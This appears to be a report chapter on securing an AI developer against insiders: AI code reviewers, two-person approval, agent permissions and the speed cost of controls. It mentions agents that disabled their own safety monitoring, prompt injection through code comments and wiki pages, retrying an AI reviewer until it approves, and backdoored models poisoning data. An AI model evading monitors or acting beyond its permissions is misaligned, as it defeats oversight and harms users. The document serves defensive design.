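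An agent that uses its user's permissions to launch runs can do anything the user can, including things the user never intended. In December 2025, an incident at Amazon's cloud division interrupted a service that shows customers their costs. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon blamed user error and a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any tool. The Stack quotes the company as saying the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

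Even by Amazon's account, one person's role was enough to cause the interruption. Amazon then required peer review for production access, which adds a second person. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

### How well AI reviewers perform

Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject finished code, half of which was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Agents had submitted the wrong samples as finished, so these contained mistakes that an AI had already missed. This made the test harder than catching ordinary faults, but an AI reviewer would face the same kind of mistakes when checking another agent's work.

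*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 real changes, each with a known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects. One commercial product found only 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a team could easily think well of a reviewer that misses most of the serious defects. The strongest models tested were from the GPT-5 generation, and newer ones may do better. Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI to assist human reviewers, not to decide which changes to merge.

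Review can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and another inspected the solutions and could rewrite them.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

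Pairing different models helped when the stronger programmer reviewed the weaker one's work, but did harm when the weaker one reviewed the stronger one's. A reviewer that rewrites a change becomes its author, and nobody has reviewed the new version. The lab should let AI reviewers comment on changes or reject them, but not edit them.

These experiments all used honest mistakes. An insider would disguise a harmful change and could look for a version that the AI reviewer accepts.

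### When an AI reviewer adds independence

An AI reviewer protects against an author only if the author can't control it. Someone other than the author should choose the reviewer's model version and write its instructions, and the reviewer should load both from the protected branch. Otherwise, an author could edit the instructions in the same pull request as the harmful code. The change can also contain a prompt injection, such as a comment claiming that the security team has already approved the next section. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a small pilot in which AI reviewers that could see earlier conclusions confirmed them, so it seems sensible to hide the author's explanation and other reviewers' verdicts from the AI reviewer.

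The author also mustn't be able to resubmit a change until the reviewer approves it. A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose it wrongly approves a certain harmful change 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it approves at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. The system should send a refused change to a human, and attach the refusal to any later version. As with data filters, authors shouldn't have a private copy of the reviewer to test against. Engineers who want help with a draft can use a different AI tool.

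Even a reviewer that the author can't influence adds little if it overlooks the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes:

- **Legal questions.** *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.
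- **Forecasts.** In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.
- **General benchmarks.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models and between related ones. Yet one pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

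This evidence suggests that an insider who finds a way to fool one model may well fool others, though none of it concerns code review. If the same model writes and reviews a change, a single backdoor could affect both steps.

Song tested the overlap more directly, with 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the code and documents found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability rather than from the difference between models.

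The lab should therefore use an AI reviewer in addition to two humans. Suppose the human reviewer misses 30% of harmful changes, and the AI reviewer would catch a fifth of those. Together they miss 24%. But if the human relies on the AI and begins to miss 37.5%, together they miss 30%, and the gain is lost. As with two human reviewers, the lab should hide each reviewer's decision from the other until both have decided.

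Tests that the agent making the change can't see or edit may be a better automated check than another model's opinion. In Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, agents worked on projects made up of 20 connected requests and completed 51% of the projects correctly. When hidden tests found a fault and the agent was told once that its work had failed, completion rose to 59%.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rules

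Amazon's retail business had several outages in early March 2026. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, says wrong delivery times at checkout on 2 March led to 120,000 lost orders, and an outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million. Amazon's AI assistant Q reportedly contributed to the first incident. The second followed a production change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process.

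*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The newspaper also saw two versions of an internal document. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and the later one did not, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

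Amazon denies much of this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Business Insider described a different rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems. This report and Amazon's denial could both be true, because the reset as reported covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI had helped make it.

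A rule based on which system a change affects is easier to enforce than one based on whether AI helped write the change. A rule for AI-assisted changes works only if the company can recognise them, and an engineer can paste in an agent's code without mentioning it. Even researchers looking for AI-written code struggle to identify it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb set aside 38% of the pull requests that might have come from agents, nearly all because the only evidence was the branch name.

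Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from a Business Insider report, traces some of the failures it describes to missing or bypassed two-person authorisation. More approvers wouldn't have helped if engineers could deploy without any, so a developer should fix such gaps before adding a reviewer.

The wiki incident suggests that anyone who can edit a page that an agent reads can influence the engineers who rely on the agent. In the lab, a product engineer who isn't allowed to change training code could write a false "recommended setting" on the wiki, and a researcher's agent might propose it weeks later. Reviewers should ask where an agent got an unusual value, and agents that work on the production path should read only reviewed documents.

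By October 2026, Amazon's engineering leaders had told staff that AI would be at the centre of software engineering. In their memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), they also warned against turning measures such as the number of code changes and reviews into targets. A reviewer whose manager counts completed reviews has a reason to approve changes quickly.

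### Permissions that keep an agent's duties apart

Each agent needs its own identity. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't rely on account names to identify agents, partly because some agents act under their users' logins. An investigator at an AI developer would have the same difficulty if an agent used an engineer's login, because the log would show only that the engineer's account had changed a file. A separate identity would let the investigator see what the agent did, but the log also needs to name the person who instructed the agent so that the review system can treat the two as one party.

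An agent shouldn't be able to approve changes, grant access, use the emergency override, or edit the review rules, logs or monitoring system. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI described two cases that October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Withholding these permissions prevents such changes however an agent interprets its instructions.

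The agent's other permissions should come from its task, and should never exceed those of its user:

perms(agent) ⊆ perms(user) ∩ needs(task)

Developers can easily break this rule by running one agent service for everybody. To be useful to the whole lab, the service would need permission to add data, merge code and launch production runs. A data engineer who isn't allowed to launch production runs could then poison the data and ask the agent to launch the run for her. Under the rule, an agent working for her can't launch it either. If an agent starts other agents, they should receive no more permissions than it has, and they all count as part of the same party.

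Suppose a researcher asks an agent to speed up the program that loads training data. The lab creates an identity for this task that can read the code, write to one unprotected branch and run small experiments on sample data, but can't write to the production checkpoint store. The identity expires when the task ends. The agent opens a pull request that lists the researcher as the author. A second researcher, who gave the agent no instructions, reviews the change and decides whether to approve it.

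## What the controls cost in experimentation speed, and how to reduce it

Machine-learning research is mostly trial and error. A researcher changes something, trains a small model, looks at the result and decides what to try next. If every trial needs a colleague's approval, the researcher spends much of the day waiting.

Suppose an experiment takes six hours and approval takes another four. The researcher finishes an experiment every ten hours instead of every six, so throughput falls by 40%. If only one experiment in twenty needs approval, the average wait is 12 minutes and the loss is about 3%. In general, if a run lasts r hours, a share q of runs needs approval and each approval takes w hours, throughput falls by

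qw / (r + qw)

The table applies this to runs of different lengths, with a four-hour wait.

| Length of run | Loss if every run needs approval | Loss if one in twenty does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96% | 55% |
| 6 hours | 40% | 3% |
| 3 weeks | 0.8% | 0.04% |

Waiting for approval barely slows a three-week production run, but it would make ten-minute tests nearly pointless. This is convenient for security, because released models usually come from the long runs.

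These figures assume that each experiment depends on the one before. A researcher with two unrelated projects can run one while the other waits for approval. That keeps the processors busy, but each project still advances slowly, and the researcher has to keep switching between them.

Reviewing also takes colleagues' time. If fifty researchers each make five runs a day and every run gets a ten-minute review, the reviews take about 42 hours a day, or 50 minutes per researcher. If only one run in twenty needs review, the total falls to about two hours a day.

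Some effects of these controls are harder to measure. A review request interrupts whatever the reviewer was doing. A researcher may not bother with a ten-minute test of an odd idea if she first has to write a justification, and then nobody will know what the test would have shown. During an incident, users may put up with a faulty model for longer because the engineer who knows how to fix it can't reach an approver.

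Slow approval can also weaken security. People who wait four hours for each approval have a reason to put several changes into one request, and a reviewer is more likely to miss a harmful line in a larger request.

### What surveys and trials have measured

Most of the evidence about how approval affects speed comes from ordinary software development. *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), from Google's DORA research programme, surveyed almost 1,000 people about how their organisations release software. It grouped them by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes failed and how quickly they restored service. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if their organisation sent significant changes to an outside board or a senior manager for approval.

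Part of this result follows from DORA's definition of performance, since two of its four measures are about speed and any approval takes time. More informatively, DORA found no evidence that outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data also supported the worry about large requests, because more approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases, which failed more often.

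A survey like this can't establish causation. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so frequent failures may lead to outside boards as well as result from them. Most of the failures the survey counted were also of a kind caused by honest mistakes, such as outages. An outside board might still stop some malicious insiders, but the survey has no evidence either way.

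Limited evidence suggests that such boards seldom refuse anything. According to the website sysdesign-wiki, the UK's financial regulator reviewed about a million changes and found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and that some boards rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, because staff may not submit changes they expect it to refuse.

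DORA still agrees that nobody should control a process from end to end, and recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change during code review. It objects to approval by people far from the work, who may not understand what a change will do. A model developer's promotion gate is much like the outside approval that DORA criticises, but it is used far less often than code review. A developer that releases six models a year passes through the gate a few dozen times a year at most, whereas it may merge hundreds of code changes a week.

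Later surveys found similar results. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) reports that teams with shorter code review times had 50% better software delivery performance and less burnout, but it found no effect on the performance of the whole organisation. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), a separate survey, links effective change management to automated testing and much less manual approval. These are also associations, and they may not be causal because well-run teams probably do many things quickly.

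Randomised trials are better evidence of cause and effect, and Meta has run some on its own engineers. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that when engineers assigned a change only to a team, having the system name one person to review it cut the time in review by 11.6%. When a whole team is responsible, each member can leave the request to someone else. A trial that spread reviews more evenly among engineers didn't change review time.

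The evidence is mixed on whether small changes get through review faster. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a literature survey, reports that they do, but *Debunking the Myths of Code Velocity* describes research that found no evidence for this. Small changes are still worth encouraging because they are easier to read.

Using independent reviewers may also slow review. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) associates faster review with several conditions, including short queues and reviewers who come from the same team and location and have a history of agreeing. Those reviewers are also the most likely to be friends of the person whose change they review. A lab that assigns reviewers at random from other teams should expect longer waits, so it makes sense to reserve the most independent reviewers for the changes that could do the most harm.

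None of these studies measured machine-learning research. The closest is *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of engineers who write software for scientists. Most received a response to a review request within a week, and 84% spent no more than five hours a week reviewing. A researcher who waited two days for review before each six-hour experiment would run 89% fewer experiments. Research code at a model developer is also unusual because researchers throw most of it away, so much of the time spent reviewing it would protect nobody.

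### Will strong security slow research?

People who have thought about securing AI developers disagree about how much it would slow the developers down. Some expect a large slowdown because researchers would wait for permission to run experiments and use new tools, lose time when false alarms lock their accounts, and hear less about colleagues' results. They expect safety research to suffer most, since much of it is testing and retraining the most capable model available, and strong security limits how many people can use that model.

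When Anthropic proposed two-party control in 2023, it acknowledged that security can interfere with productivity, but said there were creative ways to limit the effect so that research could proceed effectively. It didn't describe those ways or give any measurements.

The research organisation RAND consulted experts on a related problem, keeping a developer's research ideas secret. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out five levels of protection. They expect levels 1 and 2 to be only a small burden. Level 3, meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, brings noticeable constraints, including granting privileged access only when someone needs it. Level 4, designed to counter the standard operations of leading state hackers, also requires two people or a team to authorise access to the most sensitive ideas, and imposes strict travel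 rules. Level 5 might require staff to live on site.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the experts mostly agreed the strongest measures were costly, but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it in a particular organisation.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate secrecy from control over changes. An idea can leak through any conversation, document or screen, so rules to keep it secret affect nearly everything researchers do. A harmful change matters to users only if it reaches a model they use. A developer that wants to prevent such changes can therefore leave most experiments unrestricted, as long as it controls what passes from research into production. Its research will slow down much more if it also wants to keep its ideas and weights from foreign intelligence services.

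### Free experiments, with review on entry to production

Google's deployment check normally requires reviewed code, but Google makes an exception for a few kinds of work that it says "do not lend themselves well to human code reviews before deployment". It names the iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis. In May 2024, Google said it had alternative controls to compensate for the missing review, but it didn't specify them.

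Other parts of Google's system suggest what lighter controls could look like. Google attaches its rules to the identity under which a program runs, so different rules can apply to the same code in different places. Jobs that can't reach sensitive data may run with fewer controls. For instance, a service's owners may require only that its code be traceable. Under the default rules, Google keeps the readable source for at least 18 months, even if nobody submitted it to the main repository. An engineer can then run unreviewed code immediately, and investigators can still find out later what ran.

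Google mainly wants to protect user data, so it asks what a job can read. A model developer should also ask where a job's output can go, because an experiment that reads nothing sensitive can still produce a backdoored checkpoint, and a colleague might use that checkpoint to start the next release.

The twelve-person lab could set up a research area where anyone may run any experiment without approval. Jobs there run under research identities that can read approved code, data and checkpoints but can't write to anything on the production path. Production identities can't read from the research area. The launch system automatically saves the code and the hashes of the data for each experiment, so this takes researchers no time.

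Suppose a researcher runs 200 experiments over three weeks and finds that a new way of ordering the training examples, together with 5,000 synthetic maths problems, makes the model better at algebra. He now has a research branch with 6,000 changed lines, a data file, some settings and a promising checkpoint, each of which enters production differently.

The researcher writes a new pull request against the protected branch, containing only the 80 lines of code that produce the improvement, and another researcher reviews it. The lab doesn't merge the research branch, so the other 5,920 lines, and anything hidden in them, stay out of the protected branch. If the 80 lines need a new outside library, the researcher who wrote them has to propose its exact version in the same pull request.

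**Data.** The file of maths problems goes through data approval like any other new file. At 20 seconds each, one person could read all 5,000 problems in about 28 hours. The lab also has to know which model wrote them. Draganov and colleagues showed that ordinary-looking answers can pass a hidden preference to a model trained on them, so a backdoored research model might write 5,000 problems that look harmless but aren't. The safest course is to generate the problems again with an approved model and a reviewed program. The new problems will be different, so the researcher has to check that they still produce the improvement.

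**Settings.** These go into the reviewed configuration file. The reviewer sees how they differ from the last production run.

The checkpoint from the experiment stays in the research area. The launch system trains a new one from an approved starting checkpoint, using the reviewed code, data and settings. If the new model doesn't show the improvement in algebra, the lab finds out why before going further. The researcher may have forgotten to bring across something the experiment depended on, or may have made up the result to get a harmful setting adopted.

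The lab repeats training only for the experiments it adopts. If it adopts one in fifty, and that one was of average size, the extra training adds 2% to the computing bill.

The largest experiments may be too expensive to repeat. In that case, the lab could import the checkpoint as an exception, with approval from two people who didn't work on it. The approvers would need the launch system's complete record of the run, including every login, and would have to review the code and data as strictly as they would for a production run. A researcher who expects an experiment to be too expensive to repeat should start it under production rules. The run will probably be long, so waiting for approval will add relatively little time.

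Under this arrangement, the reviewer of the 80 lines can still miss a fault. Researchers can also sabotage one another's experiments, as the ByteDance intern admitted doing, so each job in the research area needs protection from other people's jobs. The boundary between research and production fails if the two share a machine, a library or a storage folder that a researcher can change.

### Tiers by consequence

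Even on the production path, some changes are much more dangerous than others. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the changes that need close review.

Meta has gone further than most companies to reduce review delays. In 2022, when describing its efforts to speed up review, the company said that every change "must be reviewed, without exception" (Meta, 2022). By 2026, it allowed some code changes without any human review. The number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

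Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the system that decides which changes can skip human review. It works in stages, and a change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer:

- **Exclusions.** The system won't approve changes to open-source code, to code that falls under financial-reporting law, or to code that needs extra reviews.
- **A risk score.** A model trained on past changes estimates how likely each new one is to cause an incident. By default, a change that a person wrote qualifies only if its score is among the lowest 5%. For changes by AI agents, the limit is the lowest 20%, or 50% for tasks with a good record.
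- **An AI reviewer.** It reads the change and must be at least eight-tenths confident that every part is safe.

Each type of task an AI agent performs also needs a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals, and Meta caps the number of changes the agent can make in a day. An agent's approved changes enter the code after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. A person's change may go in at once, with human review afterwards, or with no human review if it passes stricter checks.

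Meta also skips individual review when a fixed script makes the same mechanical edit in thousands of places. Engineers approve the script once and accept everything it produces. If the script uses a language model, its output can vary, so each change goes through the risk score and the AI reviewer.

The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes by the time of the paper and merged about 331,000 of them. These changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often as others, and engineers reverted them a third as often. The median review time was 35% shorter than for changes people reviewed. But the system picks the least risky changes, so its incident rate would be low even if its checks caught nothing. Adams and colleagues say these comparisons don't establish cause and effect.

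The results are also weak evidence about insiders. The risk score predicts accidents from past changes, and an insider would write a change that looked like the safe ones. Requiring a good record doesn't stop someone who behaves well for 60 days before making a harmful change. When Meta's system waives human review of an engineer's change, one person and a program put it into production, which two-person control is supposed to prevent.

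A model developer can still use tiers, but should base them on what a change could affect and not on how risky it looks. The repository and the launch system should assign the tier automatically, because an author who could choose it would choose the lowest. For the twelve-person lab, the tiers might be:

| What someone wants to do | Approval | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Run an experiment in the research area | none; the system saves a record | sabotage of other experiments |
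| Change a production setting within an approved range | automatic check | an insider picks the worst value allowed |
| Start a post-training run with newly written code | a second person, while the run is in progress | wasted computing time |
| Change production code, data, reward settings or the system prompt | a second person, beforehand | the reviewer misses the harm |
| Send weights outside the lab or change the list of approvers | three people, beforehand | collusion; long delays |

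### Approved ranges

An approved range lets one person adjust a setting quickly but limits the damage they can do. In the earlier example, an insider raised a web forum's share of the training text from 10 billion tokens to 100 billion. If the lab allows changes of up to 20%, the insider can raise it to only 12 billion.

The lab must measure the 20% from the value that two people last approved. If it measures from the current value, an insider can make the share more than ten times as large through 13 increases of 20% each.

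For some settings, the lab can calculate where the range should stop. In the reward example, a detailed answer to a dangerous request scored 0.9 − 0.8λ and a refusal scored 0.2, where λ sets how heavily harm counts. Training favours the detailed answer whenever λ is below 0.875. With a range of 0.9 to 1.2, training would favour the refusal in this pair, though the lab would have to check many other pairs before trusting that range. If it can't be confident about any range, the setting should stay in the tier that needs a second person beforehand, where the table puts reward settings.

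Two settings may each be within their allowed ranges but cause harm together, so the automatic check should test the whole configuration.

An automatic check can also block a change that a colleague has approved. DORA gives the example of blocking any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a threshold. A lab could use such a check to stop an approved change from giving any one source more than a fixed share of the training text.

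### Review after the work has started

Review after the fact works when the lab can undo everything a change did before the review. Training is a good candidate, because a model can't harm users until someone releases it.

Suppose a post-training run takes a day and its new code needs four hours for approval. The lab could let the run start provisionally, before approval. The launch system would block anyone from releasing the run's checkpoints or using them in another job until a second person approves the code. If the reviewer refuses, the system would stop the run and delete its checkpoints. If reviewers refuse one run in twenty, the lab saves four hours on each approved run and wastes an average of 12 minutes of computing time per run.

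The provisional run has to be isolated, since unreviewed code could damage other jobs. The reviewer should also finish early, because a reviewer who finds something odd after the run has used a million dollars of computing time will feel pressure to let it pass.

This approach is much less suitable for system prompts and safety filters. The lab can restore an old prompt in seconds, but it can't take back what the model said to users in the meantime. For example, xAI removed Grok's offensive instructions in July 2025, but that didn't undo the harm. Changes that users will see need approval beforehand, unless an engineer is restoring a version that was already approved.

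### Shorter waits

Automated checks should run before a person sees a request. If the tests fail or a setting is out of range, the author can fix the problem without taking up a reviewer's time. Reviewers may start to treat a passed check as proof that a change is safe, so the review tool should show what each check covered.

Much of the wait for approval is usually time in a queue, which grows sharply as reviewers get busier. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length in the usual way, the average time from request to decision is

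s / (1 − u)

where s is the average time to review one request and u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With ten-minute reviews, a request takes 20 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time, 100 minutes at 90%, and 200 minutes at 95%.

In the lab with fifty researchers, one run in twenty needs review, which comes to about two hours of work a day. If one person is on duty and drops other work whenever a request arrives, the average request takes about 14 minutes, far less than four hours. The interruptions make it harder for that person to concentrate that day. An insider who knows the schedule can also wait until an accomplice is on duty. The lab can use a duty reviewer for routine changes and pick reviewers at random for the higher tiers.

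A response-time target makes the wait for review predictable, for instance one hour for a request that is holding up a run and one working day for anything else. The target should apply to the first response, including a refusal or a question, so that reviewers have no reason to approve a request without reading it.

When the chosen reviewer doesn't respond within the target time, the system should pass the request to a reserve. If two approvers are on call at night and each answers 80% of the time, nobody answers 4% of the time, and adding a reserve cuts this to 0.8%. Each added approver is also another account that a thief could steal, so the reserve should be able to approve only requests that the system has passed on. An author could exploit the switch by submitting a change when he knows the first reviewer is asleep, so the system should choose the reserve at random and log why it switched.

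During an incident, a lab needs to be able to act even if no approver responds. Google's emergency override covers outages and failures of the checking system itself, which could otherwise block every repair, but Google treats it as a last resort. DORA advises making the regular process fast and reliable enough for emergencies too, which would leave fewer overrides for security staff to investigate.

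### What to measure

A lab can't tell whether its controls are too slow, or too lax, without measuring both speed and security. These figures are cheap to collect, since the repository and the launch system already log most of them:

| Measure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Share of runs and changes that need approval, by tier | a rising share may mean that the rules have spread to harmless work |
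| Time to first response and to decision, for the median request and the slowest tenth | a good median can hide a few very long waits |
| Reviewers' hours per week | a few people may be doing most of the work |
| Size of each request | growing requests suggest that people are combining changes to avoid waiting |
| Emergency overrides and exemptions | frequent use suggests that the normal process is too slow |
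| Share of planted harmful changes that reviewers catch | if this falls as review gets faster, reviewers are reading less carefully |
| Production inputs without a complete record | any at all means that something got around the boundary |

Logs don't show which experiments researchers dropped because of the approval process, so the lab has to ask them, perhaps once a quarter. DORA also suggests asking how confident people are that they know every step from submitting a change to having it accepted.

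The lab could run its own trial, as Meta did. For two months, the launch system could let a randomly chosen half of eligible post-training runs start provisionally and hold the other half until a second person approved the code. The lab would then compare how many runs finished in each group, how many requests reviewers refused, and how many planted faults they caught.
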